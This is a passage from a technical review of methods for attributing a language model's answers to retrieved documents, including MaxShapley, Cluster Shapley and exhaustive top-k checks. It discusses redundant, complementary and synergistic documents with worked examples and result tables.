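In the only experiment, the researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct 12 short invented news items and asked what colour a certain coating turns when heated, which only item 7 mentioned. They measured the effect of removing item 7 exactly, then kept it in the prompt while estimating the scores of the other 11 with eight random directions. They repeated the whole test 128 times. The coefficients shrank over the first four degrees, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those from the adapted earlier method. Liaw and colleagues call this a proof of concept and note that 12 exact removals might have been faster. Because the experiment used only one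 prompt and held its most influential item in place, it is weak evidence that the condition holds for long contexts full of related documents.

### What happens to duplicates

Better estimates of leave-one-out scores don't help with duplicates, because their exact scores are already zero. AttriBoT and the sketching algorithm both have this limitation. Liu and colleagues strongly recommend deleting duplicates before scoring. This is easy when the text is identical but harder when two articles report the same fact in different words, and it doesn't help when the aim is to credit both publishers.

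Removing groups solves part of the problem. If two copies of a fact are in the same group, removing that group removes the fact, so the group gets a high score. AttriBoT then removes the passages in that group one at a time, and both copies score zero again. But a high group score with low scores for all its members suggests duplication, and removing every pair within a group of ten takes only 45 more calls. If the copies are in different groups, both groups may score near zero, just as they would if the model knew the fact from training, and AttriBoT may discard them both. Grouping passages by similarity instead of prompt order would therefore make sense.

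TracLLM has the same weakness when it uses only leave-one-out scores, because repeated halving eventually separates the copies. It finds the planted instructions through its other two scores. When there are more than K copies, Wang and colleagues delete the passages found so far and run the search again until the answer changes. With ten planted copies and K = 5, this took 2.1 runs on average and found 80% of the passages that contained them.

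## Scoring how well each document supports the answer's points

In MaxShapley (Patel et al., December 2025, revised 2026), a language model reads the retrieved documents and rates how well each one supports each point of the answer. Simple arithmetic then turns the ratings into exact Shapley values. This requires neither ablations, which AttriBoT and TracLLM reduce in number, nor the model's internal attention weights, which AT2 uses instead. But the utility behind these values measures how well the documents support the answer, not how much they influenced it.

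### From support ratings to Shapley values

MaxShapley has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into key points, which are the separate pieces of information behind it, and filters out repetitive ones.
2. The model gives each document a support score for each key point. A score of 0 means no support, even if the topic is the same, 0.3 means that key details are missing, 0.7 means minor gaps, and 1 means complete support.
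3. For each key point, the software computes the documents' Shapley values from their support scores.
4. It multiplies these values by the key point's weight and adds them up for each document.

One test question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The answer has two key points, that Shirley Temple played the part and that she served as Chief of Protocol of the United States.

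The utility of a subset S of the documents is

v(S) = Σⱼ wⱼ maxᵢ sᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is document i's support for point j, wⱼ is the point's weight, and the maximum covers the documents in S. Patel and colleagues gave all points equal weight. For each point, only the best document in the subset counts, so a weaker source adds nothing once a stronger one is present.

This utility is a sum with one term per key point, so the additivity axiom lets the software score each term separately and add the results. Each term is a game in which a coalition's value is the highest support score among its documents.

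These small games can be solved quickly and exactly. If documents A, B and C support a point at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, one can divide the scale from 0 to 1 into bands at these scores and treat each band as a separate game. The documents that reach a band are redundant within it, so they share its value equally.

| Band of support | Size | Documents that reach it | Credit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | A, B, C | 0.067 |
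| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 | B, C | 0.200 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 | C | 0.400 |

A gets 0.067, B gets 0.267 and C gets 0.667, which add up to 1 apart from rounding. Game theorists have used the same calculation since the 1970s to divide the cost of a runway among aircraft that need different lengths. If A alone fully supports a second point of equal weight, the final scores are 0.533 for A, 0.133 for B and 0.333 for C.

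With six documents and two key points, MaxShapley needs only 12 ratings of one document each, or six calls if each call rates a document against both points. Exact Shapley values require generating and grading 64 new answers. The number of tokens MaxShapley uses grows in proportion to the number of documents. It also avoids the unstable grading of regenerated answers described earlier.

### How well the scores agree with labels and exact values

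Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 100 questions from HotpotQA, 100 from MuSiQue and 95 from MS MARCO, a set of web search queries. Each question came with six documents, and two people labeled which ones were relevant. Each method then selected as many documents as the people had marked relevant. The main measure was the Jaccard index, the overlap between the method's selection and the human labels, which is 1 when they match exactly.

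On MuSiQue, with the small model GPT-4.1 nano, MaxShapley reached a Jaccard index of 0.88 using 5.4% of the tokens needed for exact Shapley values. Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality. When two of six documents are relevant, picking two documents and getting only one right gives an index of 1/3, and picking two at random averages 0.24. An index of 0.88 would mean finding both relevant documents on about 82% of such questions and one on the rest.

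Patel and colleagues also compared the rankings with those from exact Shapley values. Kendall's tau rank correlation was above 0.5 on HotpotQA and MuSiQue but only moderate on MS MARCO, where all the Shapley methods did worse. The MS MARCO documents were sometimes confusing even to people, and the model had trouble writing coherent answers from them. Questions that needed more reasoning steps were also harder. On the full set of 2,417 MuSiQue questions, some with three or more steps, the average Jaccard index was lower, though still above 0.70.

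How the model splits the answer into points affects the results. In a test on 30 questions from each dataset, leaving out the filter for repetitive points raised the index on MuSiQue from 0.76 to 0.89 but lowered it on MS MARCO from 0.78 to 0.73. Because the points have equal weight, splitting the one about Temple's film role into two would give the document that supports it two thirds of the credit instead of half.

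MaxShapley also depends on accurate support ratings. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o, now an old model, with human judges on whether cited passages supported sentences in generated answers. Both rated each sentence-passage pair as full, partial or no support. They agreed on 56% of 6,742 pairs when the humans worked independently. Agreement was 72% on a separate set where the humans saw GPT-4o's rating first, which may have swayed them.

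Some of the mismatches were probably human errors, because an independent judge who reassessed 537 pairs agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original judges. But GPT-4o was also more lenient, finding no support in 18% of the independently judged pairs, compared with 35% for the human judges.

Lenient scoring affects MaxShapley because documents earn credit even for small support scores. Suppose one document fully supports a point and five irrelevant ones each get 0.3 by mistake. All six split the first 0.3 of credit equally, so each irrelevant document gets 0.05, and together the five get a quarter of the credit. Patel and colleagues did not apply their cutoff of 0.05 to MaxShapley because, they argued, taking the maximum does not spread small scores across unsupported sources. Their reasoning holds only if the model scores those sources at zero.

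### What the best-support utility leaves out

Scoring each point by its best single document misses synergy within a point, where documents together support it better than any one does alone. In the Savrak example, document 1 names the capital of Suvsambil, and documents 2 and 3 both give the weather in that city. If the model treats "it is sunny in the capital of Suvsambil" as one point, no single document fully supports it, so the utility stays below 1 even with all three present.

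Splitting the answer into a point about the capital and a point about the weather solves this. MaxShapley then gives the documents 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, while the exact Shapley values for a model that needs both facts are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The scores differ because MaxShapley counts the capital's name as half an answer, although the model can't answer the question with that fact alone.

Adding a document also never lowers the utility, so no document can get a negative score. A page that misleads the model gets zero at worst, and gets a positive score if it supports the resulting false statement.

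### Grouping similar documents

Cluster Shapley saves computation without assuming that the best document decides each point. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, simplify the game by reducing the number of players:

1. Extract the information relevant to the question from each document and convert it into an embedding.
2. Group the documents so that no two in a group are further apart than a chosen limit. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction.
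3. Join the documents in each group into one long document, and compute exact Shapley values for the groups.
4. Divide each group's value equally among its members.

The method was tested on reviews of 24 Amazon products, with two questions per product and eight reviews per question. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a summary from each of the 255 non-empty subsets of the reviews and graded it from 0 to 10 for how much relevant information it covered. The exact calculation cost about $1.30 per question.

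For a question about the quality of a game controller, Cluster Shapley put the eight reviews into six groups, which reduced the number of subsets from 255 to 63. Two reviews that praised the low price but said little about quality shared a group, so both received a value of 0.58. Their exact values were 0.59 and 0.53.

The table shows results over all 48 questions. The average exact value was 1.08.

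| Method | Cost compared with exact values | Mean absolute error | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster Shapley, distance limit 0.70 | 2% | 0.23 | 26% |
| Cluster Shapley, distance limit 0.50 | 18% | 0.19 | 21% |
| Cluster Shapley, distance limit 0.20 | 60% | 0.09 | 12% |
| Credit in proportion to relevance | Almost none | 0.34 | 32% |
| Equal credit | Almost none | 0.33 | 158% |

Ye and Yoganarasimhan cite the 158% as evidence that equal credit is highly unfair. But the two simple rules have almost the same absolute error, which makes the large gap between their percentage errors hard to explain. Absolute error is probably the better measure. By that measure, the version of Cluster Shapley that uses the least computation removes about 30% of the error of an equal split. Cutting the error by nearly three quarters takes 60% of the computation needed for exact values.

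With few subsets, Cluster Shapley had an error of about 0.2, while Kernel SHAP and two methods based on random orders had errors above 0.4. An equal split would have been more accurate than those three methods. Cluster Shapley's advantage disappeared at about 150 subsets, when most groups contained a single review.

These errors don't include the randomness in writing and grading, because every method used the same stored grades. The reviews were only a sentence or two long, so the results may not carry over to web pages that cover several topics.

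Grouping can distort the scores. Suppose three documents state the same fact, but the software groups only two of them because the third uses different words. The group and the third document get 1/2 each, so the grouped documents get 1/4 each. Each of the three should get 1/3. Dividing a group's value equally is also wrong when two similar texts differ in the detail the question asks about.

Cluster Shapley still runs the model on different sets of documents, and it works with any utility. If the utility were the log-likelihood of the target answer, its scores would estimate influence.

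### Why support is not influence

MaxShapley takes the question, the answer and the documents as input, but does not use the model that wrote the answer. In the earlier example about the capital of Germany, it gives the page that names Berlin the same score whether the name in the answer came from that page or from the model's training.

MaxShapley is therefore a corroborative method. In Worledge and colleagues' framework, an evaluator scores how far a source accounts for a part of the output, and the choice of evaluator determines the kind of attribution. MaxShapley's evaluator is the support score. The Shapley formula only divides those scores among the documents, so it can't add information about what the model used. The four axioms still hold, but they apply to support. Under the null player axiom, for instance, a document that supports no point gets no credit, even if the model misread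 it and based a false statement on it.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model had retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. MaxShapley checks support but not causal effect. A document that supports a statement has often affected it too, especially when the model could not have known the fact otherwise, as with the greeting in Blimpton. But if the model relies on only one of two equivalent pages, the other may support the statement without having affected it.

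The evaluation of MaxShapley doesn't test for influence. The human labels record relevance, which is close to what the support scores measure. This may be why MaxShapley matched the labels better than exact Shapley values did on HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The exact values come from ablations, but they measure the quality of the new answers rather than the probability of the original one. Patel and colleagues also instruct the model not to fill gaps from memory, which makes the documents matter more in the ablations than they might in ordinary use. A direct test would compare MaxShapley with exact Shapley values for the log-likelihood of the original answer, including on questions the model can answer without documents.

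Training a model to answer correctly from retrieved documents does not seem to make its own citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan repeated their planted-text test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rewards for correct answers. On Natural Questions, one of the Wikipedia-based sets, planted words moved 13% to 15% of the agents' citations, compared with 14% for the original model. The test could have missed a difference of a few percentage points but would probably have detected one of seven or more.

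### The case for crediting support

Support scores are still useful when nobody can measure influence. MaxShapley needs only text, so it works with services that don't return token probabilities. An auditor or publisher who has the answer and the documents could run it without the search company's model. Its scores are also easier to dispute than a change in log-likelihood, because anyone can read the passage and the point it is supposed to support.

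Publishers could also reasonably be paid by support, because under influence scores a page earns less when the model already has the page's information, perhaps from training on that same page. The publisher's income would then fall as models learned more, even if readers still needed the page to check the answer. Support scores give a page the same credit whichever model wrote the answer, but they also reward pages for containing well-known facts, even when those pages added nothing to the answer.

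Anyone paying sources for supporting an answer must decide whether a second source that confirms a point adds value. If two documents fully support a point, MaxShapley gives each 0.5, treating the second as adding nothing once the first is present. Patel and colleagues describe a variant in which each additional source adds a fraction λ of the first one's value. With λ = 0.5, the two documents together are worth 1.5 and get 0.75 each. Patel and colleagues warn that this variant makes sense only for independent sources, since copied pages would otherwise earn extra credit.

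In *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026) propose dividing the credit with the least core instead of the Shapley value. The least core tries to give every group of creators at least as much as the group could earn on its own. When that is impossible, it makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. The researchers argue that this takes better account of creators' incentives, and their algorithm approximates the least core with about a tenth of the model calls that alternative methods need.

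The two rules can divide credit very differently. In the Savrak example, the document naming the capital and either weather report are together enough to produce the full answer, so the least core must give each of those pairs all the credit. It can do that only by giving all the credit to the document naming the capital. The Shapley value would give each weather report a sixth of the credit, while the least core would give them none.

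## Checking scores against exhaustive search

Nematov and colleagues measured the utility of every subset of ten documents to compute two references for attribution scores. They compared the scores with exact Shapley values to check each estimator's accuracy. They also compared them with the exhaustive top-k set, the k documents whose joint removal lowers the utility most, to check whether the highest scores go to the documents that matter most together. Two estimators came close to the exact Shapley values, but the documents with the highest exact Shapley values matched the exhaustive set only moderately well.

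### Questions, documents and budgets

The test used 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Each question came with ten documents: five relevant, four on the same topic but unhelpful for answering it (hard negatives), and one irrelevant. Three small open models answered the questions: Qwen (3 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Llama (8 billion). A judge model accepted 64% to 72% of their answers on Natural Questions and 73% to 84% on BioASQ. Wrong answers belong in the test because they also have sources to find.

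The utility was the summed log-likelihood of the target answer. Nematov and colleagues computed exact Shapley values and leave-one-out scores, along with estimates from Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, Beta Shapley, Kernel SHAP and ContextCite. Each of these four estimators was given 32, 64 or 100 measured utilities per question. The largest budget equals ten measurements per document, the rule that Randl and colleagues use, so the experiment also tests that rule at a size where it needs far fewer measurements than exhaustive search.

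For a given k, the exhaustive top-k set is the set S of k documents that maximizes

v(D) − v(D without S)

With ten documents, the search tries 45 subsets for k = 2, 120 for k = 3, 210 for k = 4 and 252 for k = 5. An exact Shapley calculation has already measured all of these subsets, so the search needs no more model calls.

Exhaustive search is also practical on its own when k is small. Finding the best pair among ten documents takes 46 measurements, one for the full set and one for each pair removed. That is fewer than the 64 or 100 the estimators needed for their best results, and it gives the right pair every time. Twenty documents still form only 190 pairs, though they form 15,504 sets of five. An engineer who wants to know which two documents to remove is therefore better off searching for them directly.

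### Agreement with exact Shapley values

With 100 measurements, about a tenth of the subsets, the scores from Kernel SHAP and ContextCite both had a Pearson correlation above 0.95 with the exact Shapley values. Kendall's tau, which compares only the order of the documents, was lower, above 0.7 on BioASQ and above 0.6 on Natural Questions. Ten documents form 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.6 means nine pairs are in the wrong order.

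The two figures are compatible because a few large scores dominate the Pearson correlation. Suppose the exact scores are 10 and 5 for two documents and between 0 and 0.7 for the other eight. An estimator that gets the two large scores right and shuffles the eight small ones has a Pearson correlation above 0.99, but its tau averages only 0.38. The low tau is less worrying than it looks, because the order of eight documents that hardly matter is seldom important. Nematov and colleagues call their first measure a rank correlation, but they probably compared the scores themselves, since a correlation of 0.95 between ranks would normally go with a tau above 0.8.

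A high correlation can also hide an error that does matter. If five of the ten documents are duplicates that each supply the whole answer, the Banzhaf values add up to less than a third of the total, but they still correlate perfectly with the Shapley values because correlation ignores scale. ContextCite estimates something close to Banzhaf values, so its high correlation does not show that its scores would divide a payment correctly. The average error of the scores is a better measure for that purpose.

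Most of the methods agreed with the exact values on the highest-scored document for about 80% of the questions. Agreement was almost as high on the top three and top five documents for Kernel SHAP, ContextCite and Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley. Leave-one-out and Beta Shapley did worse. Extra measurements barely improved Beta Shapley's agreement and sometimes reduced it, which is expected because at most settings the method converges to something other than the Shapley value.

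### Agreement with the exhaustive top-k set

The second experiment used Precision@k, the share of a method's k highest-scored documents that belong to the top-k set found by exhaustive search. Across the three models and k from 2 to 5, exact Shapley values scored between 0.70 and 0.80 on Natural Questions, and leave-one-out scored between 0.52 and 0.62. On BioASQ, exact Shapley values scored between 0.78 and 0.82, and leave-one-out scored between 0.65 and 0.76. The table shows averages over the three models for k = 2 and k = 5.

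| Method | Utilities measured | Natural Questions, k = 2 | Natural Questions, k = 5 | BioASQ, k = 2 | BioASQ, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Kernel SHAP | 100 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| ContextCite | 100 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley | 100 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Beta Shapley | 100 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
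| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Leave-one-out looks better when the number of measurements is taken into account. It needs 11, and for pairs on BioASQ it beat ContextCite with 32 on two of the three models. It was much weaker on Natural Questions, where the answer is often a single short fact. Several of the five relevant documents may well have stated that fact, and leave-one-out gives no credit to documents that duplicate each other.

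With 100 measurements, Kernel SHAP or ContextCite scored higher than the exact Shapley values in 13 of 48 comparisons. These are all the cases, with the higher scores in bold:

| Dataset | Model | k | Exact Shapley | Kernel SHAP | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Qwen | 2 | 0.73 | **0.75** | **0.75** |
| Natural Questions | Qwen | 3 | 0.70 | **0.71** | **0.74** |
| Natural Questions | Qwen | 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 | **0.74** |
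| Natural Questions | Qwen | 5 | 0.74 | **0.75** | 0.73 |
| Natural Questions | Llama | 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 | **0.82** |
| Natural Questions | Llama | 4 | 0.75 | **0.76** | 0.73 |
| BioASQ | Qwen | 2 | 0.80 | **0.83** | 0.80 |
| BioASQ | Qwen | 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.81** |
| BioASQ | Mistral | 3 | 0.79 | **0.80** | 0.79 |
| BioASQ | Llama | 2 | 0.80 | **0.81** | 0.78 |
| BioASQ | Llama | 3 | 0.79 | 0.78 | **0.81** |

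With 64 measurements, both estimators also beat the exact values by 0.01 for Qwen on Natural Questions at both k = 2 and k = 3.

No estimate can beat the exact Shapley values at matching themselves, so these cases show that Precision@k measures something other than closeness to the Shapley values. Most of the 13 wins could be luck, because the largest margin in the table is 0.04 and, with 100 questions, a precision of about 0.78 at k = 2 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. ContextCite may also have a slight real advantage. Removing two to five documents leaves five to eight, and ContextCite's random subsets are mostly near that size, while a Shapley value gives as much weight to nearly empty prompts.

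The slides for *Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a talk on the same work by Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, describe the precision as "decent" but "not optimal" and attribute the shortfall to interactions between documents. A small example shows how interactions can lower precision.

### Why a ranking can't match every best set

Suppose documents A and B supply the same part of the answer, worth 10 in utility, and document C supplies a different part worth 4. Removing A or B alone does not lower the utility, so the best single document to remove is C. The best pair to remove is A and B, because removing both loses the 10. The best sets are therefore not nested, since C is not in the best pair.

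Any ranking produces nested sets, because its top two always include its top one. In this example, the best single document is C but the best pair is A and B, so no ranking can reach a precision of 1 for both k = 1 and k = 2. The Shapley values of A, B and C are 5, 5 and 4, so ranking by them gives the best pair but not the best single document. The leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 4, so ranking by them puts C first, which is right for k = 1 but limits precision to at most half for k = 2.

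For any single value of k, some ranking puts the best set of k documents at the top, but ranking by Shapley values may not. If A and B in the example were instead worth 10 only when both are present, and C stayed the same, the Shapley values would still be 5, 5 and 4, but the best pair would be different.

| Documents removed | Drop if A and B are redundant | Drop if A and B are synergistic |
|---|---|---|
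| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 |
| A and C | 4 | 14 |
| B and C | 4 | 14 |

In the synergistic case, removing A destroys the part worth 10, so it is better to remove C second than B. A and B are the top pair by Shapley value but the worst pair to remove. Since the Shapley values are identical in the two cases, no rule that uses only those values can find the best pair in both. This limits what a better estimator could achieve, and a precision of 0.77 for exact Shapley values does not imply a faulty calculation.

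The same problem arises in research on training data. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies how to find the set of training examples whose removal changes a model's prediction most. It proves that ranking examples by their individual effects can miss this set, even in linear regression with each effect computed exactly. In one case, removing a group of duplicate examples together has a far larger effect than their separate effects suggest.

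They also tested a greedy search, which removes the most influential item, measures the effect of removing each remaining item, and repeats. It found more influential sets than a fixed ranking did on regression, classification and a small neural network. For documents, choosing five out of ten this way takes 41 measurements. In the synergistic example, greedy search removes A or B, finds that C now has the larger effect, and reaches the full drop of 14. In the redundant example, it removes C first and cannot undo that choice, so it ends with a drop of 4. Hu and colleagues also note that the search fails if the most influential single item is not in the most influential set.

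### Correcting for chance

Choosing k documents out of ten at random gives an expected precision of k/10, so the same precision is less impressive as k grows. Leave-one-out's precision of 0.60 on Natural Questions at k = 5 equals three correct documents out of five. A random choice averages two and a half correct documents and gets at least three half the time. At k = 2, a precision of 0.60 would be three times the chance level.

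A simple correction puts random choice at 0 and a perfect match at 1:

corrected precision = (Precision@k − k/n) / (1 − k/n)

Applied to the averages over the three models, it gives:

| k | Exact Shapley, Natural Questions | Leave-one-out, Natural Questions | Exact Shapley, BioASQ | Leave-one-out, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
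| 5 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.34 |

The uncorrected precision of the Shapley values is nearly flat from k = 2 to k = 5, but the corrected precision falls steadily. Nematov and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement at larger k to language models losing track of information in long prompts. That seems unlikely, because the test removes more documents at larger k, which makes the prompts shorter. A more likely reason is that only a few documents have much influence on an answer, and the last places in the best set of five depend on tiny differences.

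Random choice is also a weak baseline. Half of the documents were relevant, so a method that only recognised relevant documents could do much better than chance without detecting which ones influenced the answer. Ranking the documents by their similarity to the question would be a more demanding baseline.

### Comparing the size of the drops

Precision treats every wrong document as equally wrong. If removing one pair of documents lowers the utility by 8.0 and removing a completely different pair lowers it by 7.9, a method that picks the second pair has a precision of zero, though its choice is almost as good. Exact ties are worse, because the reference set then depends on how the software breaks them. In the synergistic example, "A and C" and "B and C" are equally good answers.

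It would be better to compare the drop a method achieves with the largest possible drop. If T is the method's top k documents and S* is the exhaustive top-k set, the ratio is

[v(D) − v(D without T)] / [v(D) − v(D without S*)]

The exhaustive search has already measured both utilities, so computing the ratio requires no further measurements. For the redundant example at k = 2, the Shapley values score 10/10 = 1. Leave-one-out picks C and either A or B, and scores 4/10 = 0.4.

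The ratio also needs a correction for chance, which can be computed from the same search. The average drop over all sets of size k is the expected drop for a random set. In the redundant example, this average is (10 + 4 + 4)/3 = 6, so the pair chosen by leave-one-out does worse than a random pair does on average, which its precision of 0.5 doesn't show. Questions where even the largest drop is close to zero need separate treatment, because dividing by such a small number makes the ratio meaningless.

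Some evidence suggests that the two measures can diverge in practice. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) develops a fast exact search for a class of regression problems and applies it to data including seven trials of small loans to poor households. The best set of a given size often did not contain the best smaller sets. Greedy search usually came close to the largest effect while choosing a different set, although in a trial from Mongolia one early choice left its effect well below the largest. Konrad and Kuschnig recommend judging the size of the effect and the membership of the set separately. Their algorithm depends on an exact formula for the effect of removing data from a regression, and language models have no such formula.

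### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical for sentences or long lists of documents. Checking every set of ten items out of 100 would take about 200 days at a millionth of a second per set. Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite with two faster tests that don't require exhaustive search.

The top-k drop is the fall in the target answer's log-probability when a method's k highest-scored documents are removed. Computing it takes one model call per method for each k, plus one for the full prompt. A larger drop means that the method found more influential documents. The drop is only the numerator of the ratio above, so it can show that one method beats another but not how far both are from the best. No method can beat leave-one-out on this test at k = 1, because its top document is the one whose removal lowers the log-probability most.

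In one comparison by Pan and colleagues, removing the three highest-scored sentences lowered the answer's average log-probability by 0.92 for CAMAB, 0.88 for Kernel SHAP and 0.80 for ContextCite. Removing three random sentences lowered it by only 0.11. All three methods find sentences that matter to the answer, and their results differ much less from each other than from the random baseline.

The linear datamodeling score tests all the scores, including the low ones:

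1. Draw several random subsets of the documents and measure the probability of the target answer with each.
2. For each subset, add up the scores of the documents in it.
3. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between these sums and the measured probabilities.

A result of 1 means the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), the top-k drop tests whether the highest-ranked parts contribute most, while the linear datamodeling score tests whether scores predict the relative effects of different removals.

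Adding up scores assumes that documents don't interact. Over all eight subsets in the redundant example, exact Shapley values get 0.81 and leave-one-out scores get 0.57. Exact Shapley values also get 0.81 in the synergistic example, even though their top pair is the best choice in one example and the worst in the other. Hu and colleagues ask whether a high result means that a method attributes better or only that it fits the additive assumption.

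The result also depends on how the subsets are chosen. If each of ten documents has a 50% chance of being included, only about 1% of subsets leave out exactly one, so the result shows little about the effect of removing a single document. ContextCite has an advantage because it fits its scores to subsets drawn this way, and tests that remove documents generally favour methods that also do so.

### Validating scores on a new system

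The published results come from small models and ten documents per question, half of them relevant. Anyone who relies on scores for another system should repeat the test there, and most of the work is a single batch of measurements:

1. Collect about 100 questions from real use, with the documents in the order the system retrieved them. If there are more than ten, keep the top ten and have the model answer again from those. Save each answer as the target.
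2. Measure and store the utility of all 1,024 subsets for each question. At half a second per measurement, this takes about 14 hours for 100 questions, or less with parallel calls.
3. From the stored utilities, compute exact Shapley values, leave-one-out scores, and the largest and average drop for each k that matters in use.
4. Run each estimator at several budgets and with several random seeds, looking up its utilities in the store instead of calling the model. Any number of estimators can share the same measurements.
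5. For debugging, compare the drops with the largest possible ones. For payments, compare the scores with the exact Shapley values and record the average error.
6. Resample the questions with replacement many times to see how much each result varies, and choose the cheapest method whose results are good enough for the purpose.

The test questions should include documents that are on topic but useless, because a test with mostly off-topic documents can favor the wrong method. *The Laws of Context Allocation* mixed two documents containing different correct answers with other documents and measured each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random answer-bearing document above a random other one. With 24 documents, most of them retrieved for unrelated questions, keyword matching and text similarity to the question had an AUC near 1, while leave-one-out had 0.83. When the other documents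 came from the same question but contained no answer, keyword matching and similarity fell to about chance in prompts of three documents. Leave-one-out had an AUC of 0.88 in those prompts and 0.82 with 24 documents.

Human labels can't replace the stored utilities as a reference, at least for influence. The labels in the MaxShapley tests recorded relevance, and labels that mark only one passage per fact can also mislead when the fact is repeated. In *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), ContextCite gave the marked block an average rank of 2.7 when the fact appeared only there, but 13 when the document repeated it elsewhere. The block's score also fell to about a third of its earlier value. ContextCite may have been right both times, because a passage matters less to the answer when there is a copy. *The Laws of Context Allocation* avoids this problem by measuring the share of correct answers that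 the top-ranked documents together contain, regardless of which copies they are. By this measure, leave-one-out covered 79% of the answers, 14 percentage points more than a random ranking.

Repeating part of the test with neutral text of the same length in place of each removed document can also show whether the shift in position caused by deletion affects the scores. *The Laws of Context Allocation* found little difference between the two methods. The gain over a random ranking was 13 points with replacement and 14 with deletion.

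If the utility comes from a grader or from newly written answers, the exact Shapley values are themselves noisy. Patel and colleagues ran their whole evaluation three times and combined the results. Comparing the exact values from separate runs also helps, because if two runs agree only at a tau of 0.7, an estimator that agrees with one of them at 0.65 has little room for improvement.

The stored test can help in choosing a method for prompts with many more than ten documents, but it can't confirm that the method still works at that size. For these larger prompts, one can measure the top-k drop on a sample of live answers and compare it with the drop for k random documents. Exhaustive search over pairs is also feasible for a few of those answers, and would show whether removing the two highest-scored documents causes nearly as large a drop as removing the most damaging pair.

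## Documents that duplicate, complete or depend on one another

When two documents state the same fact, or supply an answer only together, their separate scores can be misleading. Nematov and colleagues examined this in a third experiment, with 20 invented questions for each of three relationships: redundancy, complementarity and synergy. They wrote the questions with help from ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek and checked them by hand. Each prompt began with two useful documents, A and B, followed by eight that did not help. The researchers then swapped A and B, had the model answer again, and recomputed the scores.

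They published one worked example for each relationship, all answered by Mistral:

| Relationship | Question | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | What is the traditional greeting in Blimpton? | People touch elbows while saying "Flurp be with you" | Etiquette requires an elbow-touch greeting and the phrase "Flurp be with you" |
| Complementarity | What two functions does the Dream-Weaver's Loom perform? | It turns visions from sleep into tapestries | It also embeds memories in fabric |
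| Synergy | What is the salary of the most popular actor on Aethelon? | Lyra Vael is the most popular actor | Lyra Vael earns about 50 million Credits per project |

In the redundant example, the duplicate placed first got the higher score. In the complementary example, every method identified both documents. In the synergistic example, every method scored document B, which contains the final answer, much higher than document A. Nematov and colleagues published averages over all 20 questions only for synergy, and B's average was higher than A's on all three models.

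### Why the first duplicate scores higher

Nematov and colleagues call the first result position bias. But swapping the documents also changed Mistral's answer, which matched the wording of whichever document came first. With A first, the answer described the greeting as "touching elbows while saying" the phrase. With B first, it was "the elbow-touch greeting, accompanied by the standard phrase". Because log-likelihood is sensitive to wording, the document whose wording the answer matches should score higher.

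The Shapley formula shows which explanation is right. The gap between two documents' Shapley values is

φ_A − φ_B = Σ w(S) [v(S ∪ {A}) − v(S ∪ {B})]

where S runs over every subset of the other eight documents and the weights w(S) add up to 1. Prompts that contain both A and B cancel out, as do prompts that contain neither. Every prompt that affects the gap therefore contains just one of the duplicates, and that duplicate comes first, ahead of any unhelpful documents. This is true whichever of the two originally came first.

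If the target answer had stayed the same, swapping A and B would have left the gap unchanged. The gap reversed, so the new answer must have caused the reversal. The same reasoning applies to leave-one-out scores and Banzhaf values. It assumes that the software deletes documents and closes up the text rather than leaving a placeholder, which would keep the second document in second place.

The model copied whichever duplicate it read first, so position affected the answer, and the scores correctly reflected that copying. Contributive attribution should do this, but the result doesn't help someone who wants to credit both sources of the fact. One remedy is to score only the tokens that carry the fact. Both documents contain "Flurp be with you", so their scores for those four words should be nearly equal.

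Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, inserted a second copy of a key passage into the prompt. On 200 HotpotQA questions, Qwen-3 8B answered 58.5% correctly with or without the extra copy, but only 28.5% when they removed the passage entirely. On some questions, the extra copy still changed which passages the model listed as its sources.

### A complementary example with a missing answer

The published answer to the question about the loom is only that it "performs two functions", which repeats the question without naming either function. If this is the whole answer, the example shows little about complementary documents, because none of the answer's content came from them.

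It is more likely to be the opening of a longer answer. The judge model accepted all of Mistral's answers to the complementary questions, which would be odd if one of them left out everything the user asked for. Nematov and colleagues report that the document placed first had an advantage here too. Under the formula above, swapping the documents can move that advantage from one to the other only if the target answer changes, yet the two published answers are identical.

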